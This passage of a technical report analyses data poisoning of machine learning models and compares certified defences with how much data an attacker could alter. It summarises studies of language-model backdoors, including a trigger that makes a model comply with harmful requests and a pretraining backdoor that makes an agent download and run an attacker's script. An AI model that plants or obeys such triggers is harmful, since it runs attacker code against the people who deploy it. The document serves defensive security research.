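Digital signatures close a different path, tampering at the dataset's host. In 2025, several government agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance titled *AI Data Security*. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), developers should require provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for all third-party datasets. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the secret key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. As long as the key is safe, an attacker who breaks into the host can't replace the files unnoticed. But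 a corrupt supplier can sign poisoned data, so the supplier's own path stays in the sum.

An attacker who controls the maintainer's account could also send a poisoned list, with matching hashes, to one developer and the genuine list to everyone else. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what maintainers distribute, so that developers can check whether they all received the same list. The log alone wouldn't reveal a poisoned list that everyone received.

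### Controls that cap a path

A quota limits how much each unit, such as an account, can contribute, so it bounds an attacker's reach only if something else limits how many units the attacker can control. With a quota of ten records per account, an attacker with 100 Sybil accounts can insert 1,000 records. The quota also has to apply over the whole collection period, because a limit of ten records a day lets each account insert 3,650 a year.

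Identity checks can turn a limit on money into a limit on accounts. If a verified account costs at least $20, an attacker with $1,000 can hold at most 50 accounts, and a quota of ten records per account limits the attacker to 500 records. The weak point is the $20 minimum, because the attacker may be able to rent real people's accounts for less than it costs to create new ones. The developer therefore needs evidence about the cheapest way to get an account.

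Quotas per labelling worker and per web domain have similar weak points. A bribed worker with four accounts can flip four times the quota of labels, and a limit on pages per domain does little against an attacker who spreads comments over thousands of sites.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Suppose a developer requires five domains. An attacker who controls five can then get any number of images accepted by posting each one on all five. If the developer also takes at most 100 images from each domain, the attacker can get at most 100 different images accepted with five domains and 1,000 with 50. These limits assume that no honest site copies his images. If some do, he needs fewer domains of his own.

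A cap on the whole path works without knowing who controls each account. If the bank takes at most 200 customer uploads in total, even an attacker with a million accounts can't insert more than 200 records. The attacker could still fill all 200 places and displace 200 genuine uploads. Counting both insertions and removals, that makes 400 changed records, or 800 changed training examples if each record becomes two.

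### Controls that only lower a rate

Suppose a filter removes 90% of the poisoned pages an attacker plants. If he needs 250 to get through, he can plant about 2,500. A filter that removes 99% would force him to plant about 25,000, which may be enough trouble to deter him, but if planting a page takes no money or effort, he can plant as many as he needs.

Adding a filter to a cap on submissions does not lower the upper bound. Suppose an attacker can submit at most 300 pages and each has a 10% chance of passing the filter. He should expect 30 to pass, and if pages pass independently of each other, the chance that more than 50 do is below one in 1,000. But he can run the filter on his own computer until he finds wording that passes, then submit 300 pages written in the same way, so the bound is still 300.

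Good results against known attacks don't remove this problem. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares each image with a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. In tests with three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. But an attacker who plants more images or uses another method may get more than 20 past the filter.

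A filter's success rate can also fall sharply when one of its conditions fails. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that needs 100 clean reference images. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned examples when all 100 were clean, but 3.11% when one was poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences against the attacker who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot. Both make the attack harder without limiting the number of successful edits.

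One control is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when it will copy a given page. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if copying takes 24 hours, the copy misses a false edit with a probability of about 1 − 2.5/24. Carlini and colleagues give this as 89.5% of articles protected.

They add that the figure assumes an attacker without Sybil accounts who restores his edits after editors undo them. With such accounts, he could make about ten edits in a row to the same article, each lasting 2.5 hours, and keep the false text there almost all day. The figure is also an average, and articles differ widely. On a page that few people read, a false edit may last for weeks, and then the order of copying makes no difference.

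Random order leaves 10.5% of articles exposed, which is higher than the estimated 6.5% success rate against the present, predictable order. We can't tell how much random order would help by comparing these figures, because the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious estimate and the 10.5% comes from an average review time.

The other defence is to hold each snapshot for a day before publishing it and to apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Corrections from everyone else wait for the next snapshot, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove good text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of false edits that are reverted from 50% to 90%, leaving 100 of every 1,000 instead of 500.

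A hold works better against repeated edits than random order does, because moderators have a day to examine whichever version Wikipedia copied. But the 90% comes from edits that somebody eventually reverted. The data leaves out false edits that nobody noticed, which are the kind an attacker will try to make. A developer who trains on the snapshot should therefore still count every article the attacker could edit.

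### What a random audit can support

A developer can also check a random sample of the collected data by hand. Suppose a fraction q of the records is bad and reviewers recognise every bad record they see. The chance that n randomly chosen records are all good is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. If the reviewers find nothing, the developer can rule out every value of q that would make such a result very unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5%, the largest value that remains is the solution of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05:

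$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the bank checks 300 of its 50,000 records and finds no bad ones, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the records, or 500, are bad. If it checks 3,000 and still finds none, the limit falls to about 50. The 95% means that if the number of bad records exceeded the limit, the audit would miss all of them less than 5% of the time.

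This is a real upper limit, but making it small requires a large audit. To show that at most three of the 50,000 records are bad, the audit must be large enough that it would probably have caught at least one if there had been four. If the bank checks a share f of its records, the chance of missing all four is about (1 − f)⁴. This falls to 5% when f is 53%, so the bank would have to check about 26,400 records.

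The bank has to choose the sample at random after the data arrive, since a broker who knows which records the bank will check can keep those clean. An audit can't find missing records, so it doesn't bound the number of deletions. A bad record may also be a genuine one that somebody altered, which counts as two changes.

The most serious problem is the assumption that reviewers recognise bad records. Zeng and colleagues tested this with images, and Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks. When the attacker had altered the picture slightly and left the label alone, the annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images, which is close to what random guessing would achieve. They did much better when the attacker had changed the label, but still missed many.

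If reviewers recognise a bad record with probability d, the limit becomes about 3/(nd). With d at 14%, a clean audit of 300 records allows for about 3,500 bad ones among 50,000 instead of 500. If d is zero, a clean audit gives no limit, however many records the reviewers check. The developer can estimate d by secretly mixing known poisoned examples into the sample, but the estimate applies only to that type of poison, and an attacker can choose another.

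In the bank's case, the invented borrowers look like ordinary people who repaid their loans, so reading their records won't expose them. A reviewer has a better chance of catching them by asking for proof that each borrower exists and that the payments took place. Asking for proof makes each check slower and more expensive, but it tests where a record came from, which is harder to fake than its contents.

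### Retraining on new data

Most developers retrain their models, so a limit on each delivery doesn't by itself limit what an attacker can do over time. Suppose a broker can add three records a month but can't alter or withhold any, and each record becomes one training example. After a year, it could have inserted 36. Whether all 36 count toward the upper bound depends on how the bank retrains.

If the bank trains models from scratch each month on everything it has collected, k applies to the whole history, so the bank has to compare it with all 36 insertions. If it trains them from scratch on only the latest three months of data, only the nine insertions from those months count.

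If the bank instead continues training last month's model on the new records, a certificate for that training covers only those records. It doesn't cover poison that already influenced last month's model, just as it wouldn't cover poison in a shared pretrained model. Twelve monthly certificates with a k of 3 therefore don't prove that the final output withstands three insertions a month. Each certificate compares training runs that start from the same model, but without the attacker, later months' runs would have started from a different one.

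The bank can get a certificate for the whole history if it keeps the 25 partitions separate over time. Each new partition model starts from the previous model for the same partition and trains only on new records that the hash assigns to that partition. An inserted record can then affect only one of the 25 votes, whatever month it arrives in. In this certificate, k is the total number of changes since the first month.

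Experiments support the concern about old poison. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn tasks one after another. Their attacker could alter only the current task's data and had no access to the model or to any other task's data. Using ordinary image corruptions, the attacker could still make the model worse at tasks it had already learned and less able to learn new ones.

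*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes such an attacker partly by how many tasks he can poison over time and his budget each time. A security claim needs both numbers too, with the budget counted in examples. The paper also assumes that at each step, earlier datasets are no longer available. Developers can't audit data they no longer have, so they should keep a copy or at least record the controls in place when the data arrived.

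The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warns that learning from data collected during use gives attackers a new way in, and likewise advises developers to validate each update as if it were a new model or dataset. For a certified model, this means recalculating k and the reach after every update.

### Attackers who watch the model learn

An attacker has another advantage when the model learns continuously, because he can see how it responds and adjust his next example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for this setting. The model receives one example at a time and updates after each. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who knows everything about the training so far and can choose any example from an allowed set.

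The certificate limits the average damage over a long period. Write θ for the model's parameters before an update, θ′ for the parameters after it, and ℓ(θ) for the damage while the parameters are θ. The developer chooses a function λ that gives every possible θ a score, then calculates

$$C = \sup_{\theta,\,z}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(\theta')\bigr] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\Bigr)$$

where z is the attacker's example and "sup" means the highest value over all parameters and all examples he may choose. The expectation allows for the chance that an honest example arrives instead.

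By definition, the damage at any step is at most C + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]. When these limits are added over many steps, each λ(θ′) cancels against the λ(θ) of the next step, leaving only the difference between the first and last scores. If the scores stay within a fixed range, this difference becomes negligible when averaged over many steps. The long-run average damage is therefore at most C, however the attacker adapts. Any λ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a loose one, so Bose and colleagues search for a good λ by computer.

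Bose and colleagues tested the method on simple image tasks, such as telling ones from sevens, with 1% to 5% of examples poisoned. The damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified limit. They also applied the method to a linear model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are. A summary from ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, mentions ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of systems that keep learning from new data. But the proofs cover only linear classifiers and the estimation of averages, and the researchers leave deep learning to future work.

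Their limit on the attacker is a rate rather than a count. At 1%, an attacker supplies an average of 100 in 10,000 examples but could supply more, and the total grows as long as training continues. A rate suits a system that never stops learning, because an attacker would eventually use up any fixed number of changes. But the developer can't compare the rate with k. The certificate also limits only average damage, so it doesn't protect any particular output.

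The developer also has to show that the assumed rate of poisoned examples is right. If 1% of users are dishonest but each sends ten times as much feedback as an honest user, about 9% of the examples come from dishonest users. The proof assumes that the chance of a poisoned example is the same at every step. An attacker who saves up 100 examples and sends them all in the same hour breaks that assumption, even if he sends less than 1% of the year's examples.

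Changes are harder to count when users respond to the model. If one poisoned example alters a chatbot's answers, honest users will rate those answers differently, and their ratings become training data. The clean set contains the ratings they would have given to the original answers, so a single insertion could change every later example. Bose and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that honest examples come from a fixed distribution whatever the attacker does. A developer who counts changes must either collect feedback in a way that doesn't depend on the model under attack or accept that the multiplier may have no limit.

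### Several attackers at once

A certificate covers k changes in total, no matter how many people made them. If a claim has to hold against several attackers at once, the developer must add up the maximum number of changes each could make, even if they do not coordinate.

A claim about a single attacker can be true and still mislead, as the bank's loan vote shows. On the collected data, 15 models approve, 7 refuse and 3 refer, and k is 3. Suppose two employees at different brokers each inserted two invented borrowers, and each borrower turned one refusal into an approval. Each employee stayed within k, so neither could have changed the decision alone. Without just one employee's records, the vote would have been 13 to 9, and the bank would still have approved the loan. Without both employees' records, the vote would have been 11 to 11, and the bank would have refused.

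Filters can also do worse against several attackers. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) found in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that simultaneous attacks can install several backdoors in one model with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Existing defences left these attacks with an average success rate of 64.48% on CIFAR-10 and 84.28% on the German traffic sign dataset. Their own defence reduced this to 7.98% and 10.29%.

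Limits for each account or broker have to be multiplied by the number of attackers the claim covers, so a developer who can't estimate that number needs a limit on the whole path. For example, the bank's cap of 200 customer uploads allows at most 400 changed records even if 20 separate gangs compete for the places.

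## Comparing the attacker's reach with the certified budget

The developer adds up what an attacker could change through every write path and compares this total, the attacker's reach, with the certified budget k. If the reach is no larger than k, the attacker can't change the output. If the reach is larger, the certificate doesn't cover some of the possible attacks, and the comparison doesn't show whether any of them would work.

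The size of the smallest attack known to succeed helps to judge how serious the gap between the attacker's reach and k is. An attacker whose reach exceeds that size may only have to copy a published method. If his reach lies between k and that size, he needs a smaller attack than any published one. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't prove that no such attack exists.

### How many documents a simple backdoor takes

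Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison because the same percentage means more documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

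Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To detect this, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output was visibly degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

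The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

A budget stated as a percentage can therefore mislead. Suppose a developer's controls limit an attacker to 0.001% of the training tokens. In a set of 12 billion tokens, the attacker could insert about 70 of these documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. In a set of 260 billion, the attacker could insert about 1,550, six times the number that succeeded. Percentages can also mislead in certificates. The tool-calling certificate that covers "0.5% of the dataset" comes from the votes of 500 models trained on a dataset of 50,000 examples. If the developer trained 500 models on ten times as much data, k still couldn't exceed 250, which would then be 0.05% of the dataset.

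Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger. An 80% success rate took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula they fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about 17%, though they warn that other formulas could also fit.

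The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the developer trains. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate 16-fold, the number needed for the German backdoor fell from 90 to 20. Later clean training can also weaken a backdoor. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the German backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly removed a language-switching backdoor from Pythia, a smaller open model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

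The near-constant number is also a finding about backdoors only. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how gibberish and language-switching text in the pretraining data affect a model's perplexity on clean text. Sensitivity to this poison varied with model size and with how far training had progressed.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and followed it through the rest of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that types commands into a computer. This later training used clean data in three stages: worked examples, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

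The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so he can decide what it does long after training has ended. One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which he would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without his help.

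Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a manual page or a note about a software change, and stated that the trigger calls for the command.

When declarations made up 0.1% of the training text, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts that contained a trigger path. About half of single attempts succeeded. The rare string worked on only 10.5% of prompts. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The clean training stages removed little of the backdoor. Without a trigger, the agents almost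 never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests, so such tests would not have revealed the attack.

Each of these documents was about 200 tokens long, so 0.1% of the text is roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested fewer documents, using the rare string and the largest model. The agent produced the command for 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 documents and for 1.4% with 2,500, again counting 32 attempts per prompt. With 2,500 documents, only 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every model size they tried.

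The results for small numbers of documents are uncertain because each comes from a single training run. At the 0.1% rate, three runs that differed only in their random seed gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0% for the rare string. One 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller training set, while models of the same size had averaged 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents, which also made up a higher percentage of the training data. Neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned documents explains that difference, so chance probably accounts for much of it.

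The study also leaves gaps. The attack teaches the model one fixed command, not behaviour that adapts to the situation, and nobody has tested it on models above 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues added the documents directly to a finished web corpus, so their results don't show how many would survive a developer's filters. Still, the amount of poisoned text isn't obviously out of an attacker's reach. Souly and colleagues calculate that an attacker who got false text into 6.5% of Wikipedia, the share Carlini and colleagues estimate could be poisoned, would control about 0.27% of the Dolma corpus.

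### The smallest known attack is not a lower bound

Limiting each attacker to 249 documents may not prevent poisoning, even though 250 is the smallest number that worked in Souly and colleagues' tests. They tested nothing between 100 and 250, and they used only one style of poisoned document. Another style may work with fewer.

Better design can greatly increase an attack's success rate. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, demonstrations of the file-path trigger succeeded on 3.2% of prompts, while declarations succeeded on 92.7%. If Hu and colleagues had tried only demonstrations, 0.1% might have seemed nearly harmless. For the same reason, their failure with 250 documents doesn't prove that 250 documents can't plant a command-running backdoor.

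Attacks on image classifiers vary just as much. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned photographs by adding a black square and changing their labels. With a square of 16 by 16 pixels, the attack succeeded 70% of the time using 32 poisoned images among 1.28 million. With a single pixel, 384 poisoned images achieved almost nothing, but 1,281 gave a success rate of 67%.

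Experiments like these can only show that a certain number of changes is enough for an attack. Showing that a smaller number is not enough takes a proof that rules out every possible attack of that size. An attacker provably needs at least k + 1 changes to alter an output that has a certificate, but without a certificate we can only claim that the attacker needs at least one.

### What limits k

With m partitions, the certified budget k is at most m/2, and it reaches m/2 only if the vote is unanimous. If 70% of the models choose the winner and 20% choose the runner-up, k is only about a quarter of m. Covering 250 inserted documents then takes about 1,000 partitions, instead of the 500 needed with a unanimous vote.

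More partitions leave less data for each model. Wang and Feizi measured the effect using ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which they had shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. In the table, the first row shows a single model trained on all the data, and the last column gives the time taken to classify 50,000 test images.

| Partitions | Highest possible k | First guess correct | Correct class among 100 guesses | Training time | Test time |
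|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.53% | 97.03% | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 35.92% | 92.70% | 3.7 hours | 28.9 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 32.06% | 91.95% | 3.3 hours | 32.1 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 25.96% | 88.72% | 3.0 hours | 47.2 seconds |
| 9 | 4 | 23.57% | 86.85% | 2.9 hours | 58.9 seconds |
| 16 | 8 | 18.29% | 83.17% | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds |

With 16 partitions, accuracy fell by about two-thirds, and the certified budget was at most eight changes among 1.28 million images. Accuracy fell much less when the model was allowed 100 guesses, so an easier task can support more partitions.

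Every answer also takes m model runs. If each model is as large as the single model that the ensemble replaces, an answer takes m times as much computation. Wang and Feizi reduced this by dividing the width of each model's layers by the square root of m. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so in theory each model needs 1/m as much. In practice, 16 small models took about eight times as long as one large model to classify the test images, but they took less time to train.

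A developer can estimate the right number of partitions before training the whole ensemble. Wang and Feizi found that where the vote was accurate, it was only a little more accurate than a single model trained on one partition's share of the data. The developer can therefore train one model on a small fraction of the data and check whether it is accurate enough. If a model needs n examples to be accurate enough and the training set has N, the developer can use up to about N/n partitions.

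Sometimes N/n is very small. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting a dataset of linked items into 100 partitions cut accuracy to just over 20%. Training on unlabelled data as well generally restored it to 70–80%. But when the attacker could alter both labels and links, the data supported only about ten partitions, and hardly any predictions withstood even one change.

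### Could a better method do much more?

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all defences, not only those that use votes. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right. According to the conjecture, no defence can guarantee the right answer for that input if more than about N/n (up to a constant factor) of the N training examples are poisoned.

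If 500 records are enough to judge a particular loan application and the bank has 50,000, then N/n is 100. With 100 partitions of 500 records each, the bank could get a k of up to 50. If the conjecture is right, a better method could improve on this by a constant factor but couldn't raise k into the thousands.

Because n depends on the input, rare subjects are the easiest to attack. If only ten of 100 million documents mention a particular company, a learner would need a random sample of about 10 million to expect to find one. N/n is then about ten, so a handful of poisoned documents might be more than any defence could tolerate, however large the training set.

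The conjecture is more encouraging for common subjects. It implies that if n stays the same, a developer who collects ten times as much clean data can tolerate ten times as many poisoned examples. Extra clean data didn't protect the models in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but those models had no defence that used it. A developer who uses the extra data to create more partitions gains protection.

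Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and it's hard to apply. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that n is usually unknown, and they think the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who can only insert examples and want to lower overall accuracy. When they tested simple linear classifiers with 3% poison, the best known attacks raised the error rate by less than four percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits, but by more than 30 on a collection of emails.

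The m/2 ceiling is less fundamental, because it assumes that one poisoned record is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this assumption for flipped labels. From the number of flips needed to move each model's vote to each rival outcome, they calculate the fewest flips that would change the overall result. In the bank's vote of 15 to approve, 7 to refuse and 3 to refer, an attacker has to turn four approvals into refusals. If each of those four models withstands two flipped labels and changes its vote at the third, the attacker needs 12 flips, so the budget for flipped labels is 11 instead of 3. But this result doesn't cover invented borrowers, and their main tests use a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks.

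### No certificate for large-scale pretraining

No published certificate appears to cover the pretraining of a large language model. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, though it may have missed some. The closest work is by Ghitu and Wicker, whose certificates cover the data used after pretraining.

Partitioning doesn't easily extend to pretraining. To withstand 250 inserted documents, a developer needs at least 500 partitions. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves 520 million each. At the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The main obstacle is that each small model is far less capable, since running all 500 would take roughly as much computation as running one large model. Covering 40,000 inserted documents would take 80,000 partitions, each with enough text for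 a model of about 160,000 parameters.

The table sets the three numbers side by side. The entries in a row come from different systems, so they show only rough magnitudes.

| Training data | Attacks that succeeded | What an attacker might reach | What certificates supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 250 documents for gibberish; about 500,000 for commands that run reliably | About 40,000 pages from one propaganda site in a public archive, before filtering | No certificate found |
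| Fine-tuning examples | 50 to 90 for a change of language | 2,000 labels, for one of 30 workers sharing 60,000 items | A median k of 248 for tool calls |
| Photographs | 32 for a conspicuous patch | At least 40,000 images for $60 a year | A k of at most 8 with 16 partitions |

For photographs from the web, the attacker's reach is thousands of times larger than k, and a published attack fits easily within that reach. The comparison looks better for fine-tuning. An attack with the 90 poisoned examples would be within a k of 248 even if each example counts as two changes, although one bribed worker could far exceed that k.

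### What to do when the reach exceeds k

The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its small broker, with five accomplices among the customers, could make 190 changes, but the applicant's approval withstands only three.

Reducing the attacker's reach is often the best place to start, because it makes attacks harder whether or not a certificate covers them, and it may not require new training methods. This usually means losing some data, as with strict hash checks. Some of the attacker's paths are also hard to close, since a developer can't exclude every web page with a comment section without losing many good pages.

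Counting a different unit is useful when one party can make many changes but can't easily pose as several. With one partition per broker, the small broker can change only one vote. The five accomplices can each change two more, one by uploading a record and one by correcting a record, provided that the corrected record stays in its partition. The reach falls from 190 changes to 11 votes, but the bank's twelve models can withstand five at most. If the bank also keeps customers' uploads and corrections out of the training data, the reach falls to one vote. The earlier approval by 8 votes to 3 can withstand two changed votes, so it would be safe from this broker.

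Raising k makes sense when data are plentiful and the task is easy, because the accuracy lost to extra partitions may be small. To withstand 190 changes, the bank would need at least 380 partitions, and with 380, only unanimous approvals could qualify. If it has 50,000 training examples, each model would learn from about 130. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the number of examples each partition needs, which is how Ghitu and Wicker could manage with 100, but the claim then depends on the pretrained model being clean. Abstaining whenever an output's k is below the reach avoids retraining, but if the certified share is low, people will have to handle most cases.

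Narrowing the claim takes the least work, and the narrower claim may still be useful. If the certificate for a particular tool call supports it, a developer could claim that no outsider limited to inserting 200 fine-tuning examples can change that call. The claim could also cover one bribed worker but exclude the supervisor who can edit every label. Anyone relying on such a claim needs to see the exclusion next to it, because what it leaves out may be the larger danger. Hu and colleagues' backdoor entered through the pretraining data and survived later clean training, so a certificate for the fine-tuning data would not have covered it.

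If none of these options produces a claim worth making, the developer should base the security claim on something other than the certificate. For agents, a claim about actions may be stronger than one about training data. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. If the system blocks every download from unapproved addresses, the agent can't fetch the attacker's script from any of them, whether the attacker poisoned 250 documents or 500,000. The developer then needs evidence that the block works and that the agent can't get around it, but doesn't need a limit on the number of poisoned documents.

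The voting models may still be worth keeping as an extra defence. In Wang and Feizi's tests, 16 partitions cut the success rate of the 32-image attack from 70% to 23%, although 32 insertions are four times the highest possible k. With 128 poisoned images, however, the attack succeeded 84% of the time.

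## Giving every premise an owner

Comparing reach with k requires numbers from different departments and often different companies. When the bank calculated that a small broker with five accomplices could make 190 changes, it relied on a delivery limit, identity checks, processing code and an assumption about how many customers a broker might recruit. The team that computes k can vouch for very little of this.

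Reach depends on what the attacker could have sent, but the modelling team sees only the collected set. If the folder contains 31 records from the small broker, that count doesn't show whether the intake system would have refused a 41st. The team also won't hear when somebody renegotiates a supplier's contract or gives a new colleague access to storage. And it has an interest in keeping the estimate low, because a higher reach may force it to retrain the model or give up data.

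The owner of a premise has to be able to check that it holds, enforce it and report when it fails. Many candidates can do only part of this. A purchasing manager who signed a contract for at most 40 records doesn't see the deliveries. An analyst who reads the delivery logs can spot a 41st record but can't refuse it. The intake engineer can see the deliveries and refuse records, but she might raise the limit without knowing that a security claim depends on it. She is still the best choice, provided the bank tells her which claims use the limit and whom to inform before she changes it.

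The owner also shouldn't be the person whose behavior the premise is about. If only the storage administrators can confirm that no administrator altered the data, their confirmation is weak evidence. CISA and its partner agencies recommend recording every change to the data in a signed log that people can add to but not delete from. Someone outside the storage team can then check what the administrators did.

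### Who can own what

The table shows a reasonable starting point for a developer that uses outside suppliers and a pretrained model.

| Owner | Premises | Evidence | What would end them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling team | Training is deterministic, the seeds stay the same, and a record's partition depends only on the record or its source | Code, seeds, software versions, repeat runs | A software update or a new partition rule |
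| Data engineering | One record affects at most a stated number of training examples, and training reads only the frozen copy | Processing code, worst-case calculation, hash of the copy | A new augmentation, deduplication or filtering step |
| Security | Only listed people and programs can write to storage | Permission list, access logs | A new account or agent with write access |
| Suppliers | Each worker has one identity and handles at most a stated number of items | Identity checks, assignment logs | Subcontracting or shared logins |
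| Dataset maintainers | Published hashes match the original contents, and snapshots follow the stated timing | Hash lists, snapshot dates | A stolen account or an unannounced change to the list |
| Provider of a pretrained model | The training data came from the stated sources | List of sources and dates, hash of the model | A new version under the same name |
| Deploying organisation | The claim covers the attackers that matter, and a named person has accepted the remaining risk | Signed list of attackers, both covered and excluded | A new use for the model |

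The modelling team's premises are the easiest to check because most of the evidence is in files. The bank can retrain two or three of its 25 partition models on another machine and compare them with the originals. Any difference shows that training isn't deterministic, perhaps because a software update changed how the machine rounds numbers. Matching results don't prove anything about the other models, so the team should record its software versions too.

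Mistakes are more likely where one team depends on another's work. Suppose the bank assigns records to partitions by broker ID, then moves to new intake software that gives one broker a second ID. The modelling team's partition rule still works, and so does invoicing, but that broker can now change two votes instead of one. The premise that each broker has exactly one ID therefore needs its own owner. Data engineering is a good choice if it can make the intake system reject any ID that isn't on an approved list.

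Software can enforce some premises without anyone having to remember them. CISA recommends checking the signature on the training database at the start of every run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. This check enforces the premise that training reads only the frozen copy, and it exposes a violation before a model is trained on changed data.

Security can own the list of people who may write to storage. It can't guarantee their loyalty, but it can make the claim depend less on it. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, which replaced the 2022 version, suggest two-person controls where necessary. If every edit to the bank's folder needs a second engineer's approval, the bank only has to assume that no two of the four engineers would work together to poison the data, rather than that all four are honest.

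A labelling firm is usually the only party that knows who is behind each of its worker accounts, so it has to own the limit on how many histories each worker labels. Where vetting isn't feasible, the NCSC advises splitting a dataset into segments so that no labeller has access to the entire set. Taken literally, this would allow one worker to label 59,000 of 60,000 repayment histories. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the NCSC also warned against giving one labeller a large portion, but it didn't define "large". The bank's contract should therefore state a number, such as 2,000 histories per worker.

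The firm's assurances about its workers are useful only while the firm is honest. The bank can rely on the firm's assignment logs for a claim that covers one bribed worker, but a claim that covers a corrupt firm requires a limit on the whole delivery that the bank's own staff enforce.

Dataset maintainers control hashes and the timing of snapshots, but many have no contract with the developers who use their data. CISA asks maintainers to publish a hash of every item, to download the items again from time to time, and to remove or flag anything suspicious that has changed. It also asks them to certify, as far as they can, that the dataset contained nothing malicious when they published it. A developer can't make a volunteer project do any of this, but it can take responsibility for checking the hashes itself.

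The provider of a pretrained model is in a similar position, except that its customers may have more influence over it. CISA advises customers to consider requiring a formal certification that a model is free from "known compromised data", but a provider that has never looked for poison could sign this truthfully. Customers would benefit more from knowing which sources the provider used, when it collected them and who could have altered them.

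ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, partly does this. It requires developers to document where their public training data came from, and recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each scraped page, and the time of collection. ETSI's reason is that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. With such records, a provider that learns a website was poisoned can check whether it trained on pages from that site.

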